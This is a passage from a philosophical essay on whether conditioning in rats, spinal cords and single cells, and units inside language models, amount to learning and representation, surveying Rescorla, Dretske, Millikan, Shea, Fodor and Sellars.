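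A rat that is full or queasy may also do less of everything. In 1994, Colwill and Motzkin controlled for this by training rats with two signals for two different foods and then devaluing only one of the foods. The rats responded less to the signal for that food than to the other signal, whereas a general loss of appetite would have reduced their responses to both.

Each of these controls is a causal comparison. An experimenter changes how two events were related, what the animal experienced beforehand, or the value of the outcome, keeps other things the same, and sees whether the response changes. A bare causal account cannot express the results, because "the tone now causes fear" is equally true of a rat that has learned about the tone and a rat that shocks have made jumpy. A structured causal account can distinguish the two rats by their different histories.

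The controls also distinguish Rescorla's rats from the nickel-titanium wire, even though the wire passes the test of unpaired presentation. The wire is sensitive to the pairing of heat and bending but not to the contingency between them. Bending it cold many more times would lower the contingency, but the next hot treatment would presumably still set the shape.

### Spinal cords without a brain

In an experiment published in 1998, James Grau and colleagues cut rats' spinal cords high in the back, so that the brain could no longer influence the hind legs. Some of the rats then received a shock to a hind leg whenever that leg hung down. They came to hold the leg up for longer and so received fewer shocks. Each had a partner that received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of where its own leg was. The partners did not learn to hold their legs up, so a general effect of being shocked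 cannot explain the difference.

Grau's group then let all the rats control the shocks by lifting a leg. The rats that had controlled the shocks before learned again, but their former partners mostly failed to learn. The cord's later learning thus depended on whether the earlier shocks had been related to the leg's position.

The group had already looked for classical conditioning in such rats. In experiments from 1990, it paired a weak shock to one hind leg with a strong shock to the tail, and shocked the other leg weakly without the tail shock. Later, the rats were slower to flick their tails away from heat when the paired leg was stimulated than when the other leg was. Because the comparison was within each rat, a general change in sensitivity should have affected both legs alike.

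This difference depends on pairing, but it may not reflect a new link. Joynes and Grau argued in 1996 that a weak shock to the leg dulls the tail reflex even without training, that this effect normally fades as the shock is repeated, and that the strong tail shock keeps it from fading. On that account, pairing preserved an existing response rather than creating a new one. This supports the sceptics who think that spinal training only modifies an existing tendency. But if Çevik is right that a similar process underlies conditioning in general, their objection also applies to Pavlov's dog, so it may be too broad.

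Spinal cords also show overshadowing, as Illich, Salinas and Grau reported in spinal rats in 1994. In overshadowing, a signal gains less strength if a more noticeable one accompanies it throughout training. What the cord learned about one stimulus therefore depended on which others were present, and protection from fading does not obviously predict this. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the same numbers as before, two equally noticeable signals would each gain 0.5 on their first trial together. Their combined strength would then be 1, so neither would gain any more, whereas either signal alone would have approached 1.

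In *The Lower Bounds of Cognition*, Allen, Grau and Meagher (2009) consider what spinal learning implies for the line between reflex and cognition. If passing these tests is enough for cognition, a piece of spinal cord has some cognition. Anyone who finds that absurd must accept that the tests establish something less, which seems the better option. The experiments show that the cord's responses depend on relations between events, which is more than sensitisation, but they do not show that anything in the cord stands for a shock.

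### Single cells

For most of the twentieth century, the prevailing view was that single cells could become used to a stimulus but could not form associations. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, re-examine experiments that seemed to show otherwise. In one, the single-celled organism *Paramecium* became faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards, as if escape had rewarded it for going that way. Later researchers repeated the experiment with *Stentor*, another single-celled organism, using some tubes that opened only at the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more often, so they could not have learned the direction from escaping.

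Beatrice Gelber's experiments of the 1950s are harder to judge. Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of paramecia and on every third trial coated it with bacteria, which paramecia eat. After this training, more of them clung to a clean wire than before. Untrained paramecia and those exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase. In later experiments, Gelber found that the effect could last up to twelve hours, long enough for paramecia to divide several times.

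Gelber's main critic, Donald Jensen, thought the wire had left bacteria in the fluid, so the paramecia were simply gathering where there was food. Gelber replied that she had routinely stirred the fluid between trials, and Jensen answered that this had not dispersed the bacteria. Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and got Gelber's result, but it disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* accepts leftover bacteria as the likely explanation. James McConnell, who studied learning in flatworms, remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze after a thorough shaking, and *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* points out that stirring might have erased what the cells had learned.

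Gershman and colleagues suggest another reading, based on Rescorla's work. Stirring spread bacteria through the dish, making food as common away from the wire as near it, and so reduced the contingency between the two. This reading seems a little strained, because Rescorla's rats had many hours to experience shocks without the tone, while these paramecia had only the short time between the stirring and the test. Gelber found that paramecia responded more to the wire with food than to food alone, so the wire probably contributed something. But neither control group in her original experiments was exposed to bacteria without the wire, and Jensen's objection can't be settled without such a group.

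Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, used controls closer to those in research on rats. They drew single paramecia into glass tubes a centimetre long and gave each a four-second vibration, with an electric shock during the last two seconds. A shock makes a paramecium jerk backwards and spin. They recorded whether it did this in the two seconds before the shock, and calculated a score that is positive if the response became more frequent over the trials. Ten cells with paired stimuli averaged 0.699. Ten others received each shock seven seconds after a vibration had ended, and averaged −0.110, which was not reliably different from zero.

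Another ten cells had ten unpaired trials followed by ten paired ones, and scored −0.020 for the unpaired trials and 0.385 for the paired ones. Hennessey and colleagues took the later learning as indirect evidence that the unpaired trials had not taught the cells to treat the vibration as a sign of safety. But 0.385 is well below the 0.699 of the cells that had paired trials from the start, and learning that the vibration means safety should slow later learning that it means shock. Familiarity with the vibration could also slow learning, and with only ten cells in each group the gap may be chance.

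Their random control avoids this problem. For fifteen cells, separate tapes set the times of the vibrations and the shocks, at intervals of 8 to 32 seconds. Fifteen others received a shock at the end of every vibration. These paired cells made substantially more responses before the shock, and they kept responding more during ten further vibrations without shock. In another experiment, cells received vibrations at two frequencies in turn, only one of which was paired with shock. Their responses increased only to that frequency, whereas a general increase in responsiveness should have raised responses to both.

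Later authors disagree about what this study showed. Gershman and colleagues write that random presentation eliminated the learning, but *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says the experiment did not rule out sensitisation. Hennessey and colleagues themselves concluded that the responses were "not wholly" due to a general rise in responsiveness. Their data support this middle position, since the control cells had only fourteen trials and the Rescorla–Wagner rule itself predicts some response early in random training.

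An early claim that *Stentor* could learn an association lacked a basic control. The cells contracted at a light after receiving light and shock together, but *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* notes that the study did not include cells that received shocks alone. In 2026 Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman returned to the question in a preprint, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. *Stentor* feeds while anchored to a surface and contracts into a ball when disturbed. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave dishes of cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell takes to stretch out again. The number of cells that contracted at the weak tap rose at first and then fell. Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм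 без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам* reports that Gershman told journalists weak taps alone do not produce this rise and fall.

Giving weak taps alone is a weaker control because it removes the strong taps as well as the pairing. Strong taps might make the cells more likely to contract at anything for a while (sensitisation), until they got used to the tapping. To exclude this, the researchers would need a group of cells that received as many strong taps, but at times unrelated to the weak taps, and none of the news reports mentions one. Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению* reports that the effect was weaker when the gap between the weak and the strong tap was too long, which could be evidence against sensitisation. If the pairs still came every 45 seconds, a longer gap would bring the strong tap closer to the next weak one, so sensitisation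 should have made the cells more likely to contract at the weak tap, but they were less likely to.

The weak tap is also a milder version of the strong tap, and it makes some cells contract even before training. So pairing may have amplified an existing response, as it may have preserved one in the spinal cord. The vibration in the *Paramecium* experiment is a better example of a neutral signal, because untrained cells rarely reacted to it.

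### Open-ended learning and sentience

Animals with nervous systems can fail these tests. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes an attempt to train eighteen flatworms by following a dim ultraviolet light with a shock. Over five blocks of trials, their responses to the light changed by an average of −0.07 per block, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* reports that amoebae, which have no neurons, learned to link an electric field with a chemical that attracts them, and that the resulting movements lasted 44 minutes on average. If even some of the single-cell results are right, simple conditioning is a poor guide to which creatures can feel anything.

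The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a more demanding guide, unlimited associative learning. An animal with this capacity can keep learning about new combinations of stimuli and new sequences of actions throughout its life, with no fixed limit set by its reflexes. They argue that this capacity marks the evolutionary transition to minimal consciousness, or sentience. They think most vertebrates have it, and so do some arthropods, such as honeybees, and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

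Their proposal requires several abilities that simple pairing does not. The animal must be able to learn about a stimulus that, unlike the weak tap, does not already provoke a reflex. It must also distinguish a combination of features from each feature alone. Suppose food follows a light alone or a tone alone, but never both together. In the basic Rescorla–Wagner rule, the strengths of light and tone add up, so the animal should expect food most strongly when both are present, which is when none comes. To solve the problem, the animal has to treat the combination as something separate from its parts.

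Unlimited associative learning also includes second-order conditioning, like that of Frolov's dog, which salivated at a black square after the square had preceded the metronome. It also requires the animal to bridge a gap between the end of a signal and the start of the outcome, and to change its response when the value of the outcome changes. Passing a devaluation test is therefore only one part of the proposed marker.

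Ginsburg and Jablonka connect this set of abilities with sentience partly because of what an animal would need in order to have them all. They think it would need to bind features into a single object, hold information over time, evaluate new things flexibly and distinguish itself from its surroundings. Many scientists also list these capacities as part of what consciousness involves. A critic can accept all this and still ask why a system with these capacities would have to feel anything. Ginsburg and Jablonka intend the full set of abilities as a positive marker, so its absence would not show that an animal lacks feeling.

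Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) use the proposal to make predictions that experimenters can check in people. If these kinds of learning depend on consciousness, people should have great difficulty with them when they do not consciously perceive the stimuli. An experimenter could flash a picture too briefly for anyone to notice, wait a moment, and then deliver a puff of air to the eye. If people learned to blink before the puff as readily as they do with a visible picture, linking two stimuli across a gap in time would not require awareness of the first, and that part of the marker would lose much of its support.

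## What makes an inner state represent something instead of merely responding to it?

The devaluation experiments suggest that a signal for food can work through an inner stand-in for the food. Such a stand-in must do more than respond reliably. A representation is an inner state that stands for something (its content), that the system uses on that basis, and that can be wrong. A belief that the forest is burning can be false and still be about the forest, whereas smoke is a sign of fire but cannot be mistaken about it.

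Suppose that a language model contains a unit that fires for French text. A unit is one number among the model's activations, and it fires when that number is high. Training shapes the unit by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the prediction error, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In a simplified network where the unit feeds directly into the scores of the possible next words, its connection to each word changes by this rule:

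change in weight = learning rate × activity of the unit × (outcome − predicted probability)

The outcome is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. Suppose the text so far is "le chat" and the next word is "est", to which the model gave a probability of 0.2. If the unit's activity is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the connection to "est" grows by 0.08. In English text the unit's activity is zero, so its connections don't change. Over many passages the unit starts to raise the probability of French words, because firing in French text lowered the prediction error. The rule has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's, with the unit in place of the signal.

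A bare causal account can report that French text makes the unit fire. Whether the unit also represents French depends on what representing requires.

### The disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot be right because it leaves no room for error, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained in the 1980s. Suppose a state in a person's brain normally comes on when they see a dog, but one dark night a horse sets it off. We would naturally say that the person mistook a horse for a dog. But horses are now among the state's causes, so on the simple theory it means dog-or-horse and the person made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, on this theory, any possible error stops counting as an error as soon as it happens. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because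 the content becomes a list of things joined by "or".

The French unit has the same problem. Catalan shares short words such as "la", "les" and "de" with French, so a Catalan passage might well make the unit fire. If it does, the simple theory implies that the unit means French-or-Catalan, and so is correct when it fires on either language.

The theory also doesn't settle which link in the causal chain a state represents. A dog affects the brain through reflected light and a pattern on the retina, and the theory gives no reason why the state should mean the dog and not the pattern. Fred Dretske's example is a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. The bacterium's magnets could have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, or correctly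 registered the local magnetic field. The same problem arises for the language model, where the chain runs from a person writing French, through the characters and tokens of the text, to the activations that feed the unit.

One way to repair the causal account is to let only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight, determine what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several difficulties with this. Even in daylight, a dog causes the state by stimulating the retina, so the state might represent that stimulation instead of the dog. A state that only dogs cause in daylight might also mean "dog in daylight" rather than "dog".

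Fodor proposed a different repair, called asymmetric dependence. Horses set off the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs no longer set it off, horses would not either. But a person with better night vision could stop mistaking horses for dogs and still recognise dogs. The French unit might pass this test. A change that stopped it responding to French would probably stop it responding to Catalan too, while further training could remove its response to Catalan without affecting its response to French.

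A trained dog salivates at a bell only because it already salivated at food, but salivating at the bell does not mean food. To exclude such cases, Fodor required the dependence to hold at a single time, so that breaking the food link would break the bell link at once. Conditioning may not meet this requirement, since the bell might still make the dog salivate years after training even if food no longer did. A harder objection is that an electrode could trigger the "dog" state whether or not dogs ever do. Researchers can likewise set the French unit's activity by hand while the model is reading English, and their ability to do so does not depend on the unit's response to French. It is also unclear why a horse's ability to trigger the state should depend on a dog's, unless people mistake horses for dogs, and that explanation already assumes that the state means dog.

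### Dretske on learning and control

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's remark that when a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, the meaning of the words she sings is irrelevant to the effect. Dretske wanted to know how the meaning of an inner state could, by contrast, help explain what that state does.

In Dretske's theory, a state indicates F if, given certain background conditions, F is certain to be the case whenever the state occurs. A wide tree ring, for example, indicates a year of strong growth. A state represents F if it has the function of indicating F. Because a state can fail to perform its function, it can represent F even when F is not the case, though it cannot then indicate F.

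Either a designer or learning can give a state that function. Dretske distinguishes triggering causes, which set a process off, from structuring causes, which explain why the process runs as it does. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. When a trained rat presses a lever because a light is on, the light triggers the movement through an inner state. The structuring cause is the rat's training, in which pressing brought food only when the light was on. As a result, the state that indicated the light gained control of the movement. On Dretske's theory, the state thereby came to represent the light.

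Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, argue that the same pattern appears in classical conditioning. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. That neuron then produced a stronger gill withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. The connection to the motor neuron already existed, but Dretske's theory requires only an explanation of why this neuron gained control rather than another. If that is right, spinal training could produce a representation even if it only preserves an existing response, provided that what some state indicated explains why the response survived.

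The French unit fits Dretske's pattern closely. Its connections to French words grew because it was active in French text, so it seems to represent French, and it makes a mistake when it fires for Catalan. The bent copper wire does not fit the pattern, because what the arrangement of its dislocations indicates about past bending does not help explain its effect on later bending. The arrangement affects later bending through its physical properties, as the soprano's pitch affects the glass.

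The main objection is that learning does not single out one thing for a state to represent. Lockery and Stich discuss birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul because they store a substance from milkweed. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the substance. The birds learned only from foul-tasting monarchs, so perhaps the state that makes a bird avoid butterflies represents only foul-tasting monarchs. But the bird cannot tell a foul-tasting monarch from a harmless one. If the state instead represents everything that sets it off, it represents monarchs and viceroys alike, and the bird is never wrong. Similarly, the language model's unit lowered the model's error by firing only when French text continued in French, yet it responds equally to a French quotation that is about to end.

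Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, imagines a region where viceroys are common at one end and absent at the other. Somewhere between the two ends, the birds' inner state changes from indicating monarch-or-viceroy to indicating monarch, but there seems to be no principled way to say where. A similar question is how much Catalan the training text can contain before the unit stops indicating French.

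Ludwig (1993) argues in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a state's function cannot explain why the state came to cause the behaviour, because the state acquires that function only when it comes to cause the behaviour. On his view, the state came to cause the behaviour because it indicated F during learning. If Ludwig is right, the past correlation between the unit's activity and French text explains the unit's effect on the output, and the unit's content adds nothing.

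### Millikan on the users of a state

Ruth Millikan puts more weight on whatever uses the state. Monkeys, for example, run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. According to *Teleosemantics*, the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps the monkeys to survive when that predator is near. In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkeys that respond are consumers. Inner states also have producers and consumers, but both are parts of the same animal.

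On Millikan's theory, a state's content is the condition that has to hold for its consumer, the mechanism that uses the state, to do its job in the normal way. The normal way is how the job was done on the past occasions that explain why consumers of this kind still exist. A frog's visual system, for example, produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes by, and other parts of the frog respond by shooting out the tongue. Those parts exist today because this response fed the frog's ancestors, so the signal means that there is frog food here. It does not mean that there is a certain pattern on the retina, since retinal patterns do not feed frogs. The signal need not have been perfectly reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be useful.

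Millikan also allows functions that come from individual learning. In the language model, the consumers of the French unit are the later computations that turn its activity into higher probabilities for French words. These computations lower the prediction error when the next word is French, so the unit seems to mean that the next word will be French, rather than that the text so far is French. On this reading, the unit will be wrong when it fires at the end of a French quotation in an English novel, because the next word is English.

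Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that a state need not represent the properties that cause it.

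Karen Neander's theory avoids it by basing a signal's meaning on what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutrition, so evolution cannot have selected it for responding to nutrition. Neander concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving. On this view, a frog that snaps at a drifting speck makes no perceptual error, but it would if brain damage made it snap at a large looming hand. By the same reasoning, the French unit represents whatever features of French text it is sensitive to, so its firing at the end of the quotation in the novel is correct.

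### Shea on success and stability

Nicholas Shea's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, covers systems without a clear division between producers and consumers. Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Something must also have stabilised these outcomes, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or their past contribution to the system's survival. The system must produce them through inner components that stand in a useful relation to the world. A component may correlate with a feature of the environment, or the relations among components may mirror relations among things outside the system.

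Shea calls stabilised outcomes task functions. In a reply to critics, Shea argues that these functions identify which of a system's outputs count as successes, and that correct representation explains success. The language model has plausibly acquired the task function of predicting the next word, and the unit's correlation with French explains some of the model's success. On this theory, the unit therefore represents that the text is French. It misrepresents the text when Catalan activates it and the model wrongly predicts French words.

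Shea also allows functions that come from design. If an engineer set the same unit's weights by hand, the unit could represent French without the model having learned anything.

Some critics think Shea's requirements are too weak. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet the robustness condition, but one that also closes them in response to light just about does. Others suspect the theory, like Millikan's, makes content too specific. The French unit helps the model only when the text is French, the next word is not a foreign name and there are no strange typing errors. It is hard to say why the unit's content should include only the first of these conditions.

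### Do the repairs add anything besides causes?

Most of these repairs add only more causal and historical facts. Fodor adds facts about which causal links depend on which others. Dretske, Millikan and Shea add facts about how a link arose and what kept it in place. Together they form a structured causal account of representation, in which a state can be wrong because it can fail to perform the function its history gave it. Some philosophers think that real correctness also requires norms and reasons.

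Critics also suspect that some of the theories assume what they set out to explain. Rabbits that freeze at the sight of dogs survive better, but so do rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog. Fodor doubted that natural selection alone could determine whether a rabbit's neurons have the function of detecting dogs or of detecting things that look like dogs. He raised a similar objection to functions that come from learning. Suppose a child has finished learning to apply an inner state to dogs and then applies it to a fox. Had the fox appeared a day earlier, during training, it would have set off the same state. The lesson may be "dog" rather than "dog or fox" only because the teacher meant to teach the child about dogs. In that case the theory relies on the teacher's thoughts, which already have content.

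This objection seems weaker for gradient descent. No teacher decides what the French unit is for. If a Catalan passage had appeared during training, the unit would have raised the probability of French words, and where those words were wrong, the program would have adjusted the weights to weaken that response. The error signal therefore gives a partial reason to count the unit's response to Catalan as a mistake. It is only partial because "la" and "les" would often have been correct predictions in Catalan too. Fodor also complained that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word, but a language model's training does end, at least until someone fine-tunes the model.

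### Detectors that only detect

William Ramsey objects that something can respond reliably, and even have the function of doing so, without representing anything. A gun's firing pin, for example, is designed to move when someone pulls the trigger and set off the cartridge. It does this reliably, but it only passes on an effect, and nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a component a representation must show that it functions as one, and that mere detectors do not.

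Dretske can reply that a state recruited by learning differs from a relay because it gained its role through what it indicated. Ramsey answers that reliable correlation alone explains the recruitment. A part can gain a role because it responds at the right time and still serve only as a switch.

The French unit looks much like a switch. French text turns it on, and it makes French words more likely. This description doesn't explain why the model would need a stand-in for French. Ramsey is more sympathetic to inner maps and models, which a system can use to work something out. If a network kept a record of a whole game board and used the relations among the squares to find a legal move, it would be using the record in place of the board. Ramsey's objection therefore counts more against single detectors than against networks as a whole.

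Conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia* strengthens a sensory neuron's influence by pairing its activity with a shock. But the neuron could be no more than a relay whose connection has grown stronger, so the slug could pass the usual tests for associative learning without anything in it representing the shock.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment challenges any theory that makes representation depend on history. An accidental collision of particles in a swamp produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. *What really lives in the swamp* sums up the objection: Swampman seems to have representations, because he gives thoughtful answers to questions, but he has no history of selection. He has also learned nothing, so on the theories of Dretske and Millikan, his inner states have no functions and therefore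 no content.

A random number generator could in principle produce a similar case if, by chance, it wrote out exactly the weights of a trained language model. The new model would contain a French unit and give the same answers, but no training would have strengthened the unit. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because people copy the model's file because the model works, and Millikan (1989) allows an item to have a function if it exists because earlier items performed that function.

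Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are mistaken. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H2O, but no such water was possible. If representation is by nature a historical kind, as species are, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible too, however easy he is to imagine. David Papineau replies instead that the theory describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Both replies are hard to accept if Swampman is conscious, because if something looks red to him, he seems to represent something as red.

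On Shea's more moderate theory, Swampman's inner states have no determinate content at first, but they acquire some as he acts, succeeds, fails and learns. The randomly generated model could likewise acquire content through further training or repeated use with feedback. Cao raises the more practical worry that historical theories fit poorly with cognitive science, where researchers freely posit representations based on how a system works now. A neuroscientist recording from a rat's brain, for example, rarely asks how each cell got its connections.

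The Swampman thought experiment is a weaker objection to claims about learned associations than to claims about representation, because learning requires a history in any case. Swampman might think of pepper when he hears "salt", but he has not learned to do so.

### Applying the theories to language models

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats language models as a test case, because they are the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything like the perception, development or evolution that supposedly gave animals their representations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for representations in a model's activations and argue that language models nevertheless meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for having them.

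They consider five conditions for representation: a model's states should carry information about the world, affect its output, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. For the first, they cite a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes trained on its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. For the second, they cite experiments in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

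Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence on structure includes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick with GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers gave it small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples of how to describe where the 1 was. When the examples covered only some directions, the model could still name the others, and it could adapt when the researchers rotated the whole scheme of directions. This suggests that the model's states for directions are related to one another much as the directions are. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone cannot determine what those states represent, since different sets of things can share the same structure.

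They argue that training selects weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution selects traits that aid survival. They see no reason why it should matter to a theory of content that genetic mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights directly towards lower error. However, training selects weights, whereas the supposed representations are temporary activations. Millikan's notion of a derived function can connect the two. If the weights have the function of improving predictions by producing certain activations, those activations inherit a function from the weights.

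Selection alone does not give a state content about the outside world. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), initial training on text selects for probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning can select against answers because they are false or incoherent, so it is a better candidate for giving a model functions that concern the world.

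French is an easier case than most because being in French is a property of the text itself. A unit that fires for text about cats might represent cats or only words about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. They also point out that causal theories have to allow for indirect connections. A barometer represents a coming storm although the storm does not cause its reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. But a long chain makes it harder to say which link the state represents. The causal connection they describe removes one reason to deny that a model can represent cats, but leaves open whether it does.

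They conclude that there is strong evidence for representations in language models, but that whether the models have beliefs and desires is still an open question. They accept that some of the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, examine a more ambitious argument. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the inner states of large models grow more alike because they increasingly approximate one underlying reality. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and measure how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. The models are aligned if the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rose as models became larger and more capable, even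 between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

Landau and Keren object that alignment leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Suppose two models both treat French and Catalan sentences as similar to each other and different from English ones. In the first, training strengthened a unit only on French, and Catalan activates it because Catalan resembles French. In the second, training strengthened a matching unit on both languages. The two models' activations could be perfectly aligned, but on Dretske's theory a Catalan sentence would cause an error in the first model and a correct response in the second.

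High alignment can also arise partly by chance in large models. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that chance correlations between activations and other properties multiply as models grow. After Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, though some of the more local similarities remained.

Landau and Keren think Shea's theory allows training to give a language model's states content, and they do not conclude that such models lack representations. They recommend studying what the states do in particular tasks. For the French unit, that would mean finding out which later parts of the network use its activity, and whether those parts predict the next word well only when the text is French.

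## Do words such as "learn" and "associate" require reasons as well as causes?

On theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's, an inner state can be wrong because it has a function, which derives from further causes and history. Some philosophers think such theories leave out reasons, however many causes they include. A person can have good or bad reasons for believing something, whereas a copper wire's bending has only causes. If "learn" and "associate" are like "believe" in this respect, even a full structured causal account might not justify applying them to a machine.

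### Russell's causal theory of desire

Desire is a useful test case because Bertrand Russell tried to define it almost entirely by causes and effects. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he wrote that desire seems at bottom to be "a push, not a pull". Discomfort causes movements that are likely to end it, and Russell called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The cycle tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. That result is the cycle's purpose, and the animal desires it while the cycle lasts. A hungry dog roams about until it finds food and then settles down, so it desired food. The definition does not require the dog to think of food.

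Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, identifies two motives for this theory. Russell wanted to explain people in terms similar to those that fit animals. Psychoanalysis had also persuaded him that people are often wrong about what they want, so that their behaviour is a better guide than their reports.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected with the case of someone who wants to eat an apple but loses their appetite when punched in the stomach. On Russell's theory, they wanted the punch all along, because it ended the behaviour. Wittgenstein also noted that people sometimes say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. This makes no sense if a wish is by definition for whatever ends it.

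Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, distinguishes satisfying a desire from fulfilling it. Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is still hungry, so her desire is fulfilled but not satisfied. If a cheese sandwich had left her contented, it would have satisfied her desire without fulfilling it. For Wittgenstein, a desire's content determines in advance what would fulfil it, even if it never comes. The connection between a desire and what fulfils it is therefore logical, not something people discover by watching what happens next.

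Russell had himself used much the same argument in 1913, as Griffin points out, against William James, who explained knowledge in terms of the experiences an idea leads to. Suppose Russell sets off to look for his dog in the next street, and on the way falls into a coal cellar where the dog has also fallen. His search has led him to the dog, but he did not know where it was.

The natural repair is to define a desire by what that kind of behaviour usually brings about, since looking for apples rarely ends in a punch. Griffin objects that observers would have to know which behaviour counts as looking for apples before they could work out its usual result, yet on Russell's theory they can only know this from the result. The repair also fails for people who usually fail at what they are trying to do, since it implies that a police force that rarely catches criminals wants them to escape.

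A causal theory that appeals to a history of selection seems to do better than Russell's definition. If reaching for fruit has persisted because it brought fruit in the past, then fruit explains the behaviour and the punch merely interrupts it. Dretske and Millikan could say this without mentioning reasons. But no one has ever succeeded in building a perpetual-motion machine, so past success cannot directly explain why some people want one. A theory of this kind would have to build the content of that desire from simpler states. The punch is a good objection to Russell's definition, but it does not refute richer causal theories, which still have to explain new desires.

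Wittgenstein made the same point about expectation. If a dog's tension at the sound of a bell counts as expecting food because food relieves it, then a dog whose tension was relieved by a blow on the nose would have been expecting the blow. This objection applies to a crude causal account of the claim that the dog expects food, but not to the claim that the bell brings food to mind, because events cannot fulfil or disappoint a link between two items.

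### Rust, parrots and the space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a more general case in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. A thermometer and a person may both respond reliably to the temperature of a room, but the person can also explain why their judgement deserves trust, and can withdraw it after noticing that they were sitting next to the heater.

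Robert Brandom, who develops Sellars's view, notes that iron reliably rusts in the wet, so in a sense it sorts its surroundings into wet and dry, but it does not apply the concept "wet". A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red might be as reliable as a person, but according to Brandom it does not understand what follows from calling something red, such as that the thing is coloured and is not green. A person who applies the concept commits to a claim that others can ask them to justify and can draw conclusions from.

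Red things cause both the parrot and the person to say "red", so a bare causal account cannot distinguish them. A structured causal account can, because the person also has many dispositions that connect "red" with "coloured", "scarlet" and "green". Followers of Sellars would reply that dispositions only determine what someone will infer, whereas concepts concern what they ought to infer. For example, someone may be disposed to always infer "ripe" from "red", even though they ought not to.

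Theories of function provide one kind of "ought", as in "a heart ought to pump blood". A failing heart does its job badly, but it has no reasons for what it does. The main question is whether this kind of "ought" is enough for words such as "learn" and "associate".

Language models are harder to compare to the parrot, because they produce the inferences that it does not. A model can state that a vermilion wall is red, is coloured and is not green. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss the view that a concept's meaning comes from its role in inference, which a model might learn from text. They think it is unclear whether statistical patterns learned from text amount to such roles or merely simulate them, without the normative force that meaning may require. A follower of Brandom might add that a model takes on no commitments, because nobody can hold it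 to what it said in yesterday's conversation. Whether anyone can do so may depend partly on how people build and treat these systems.

### Does an association answer to reasons?

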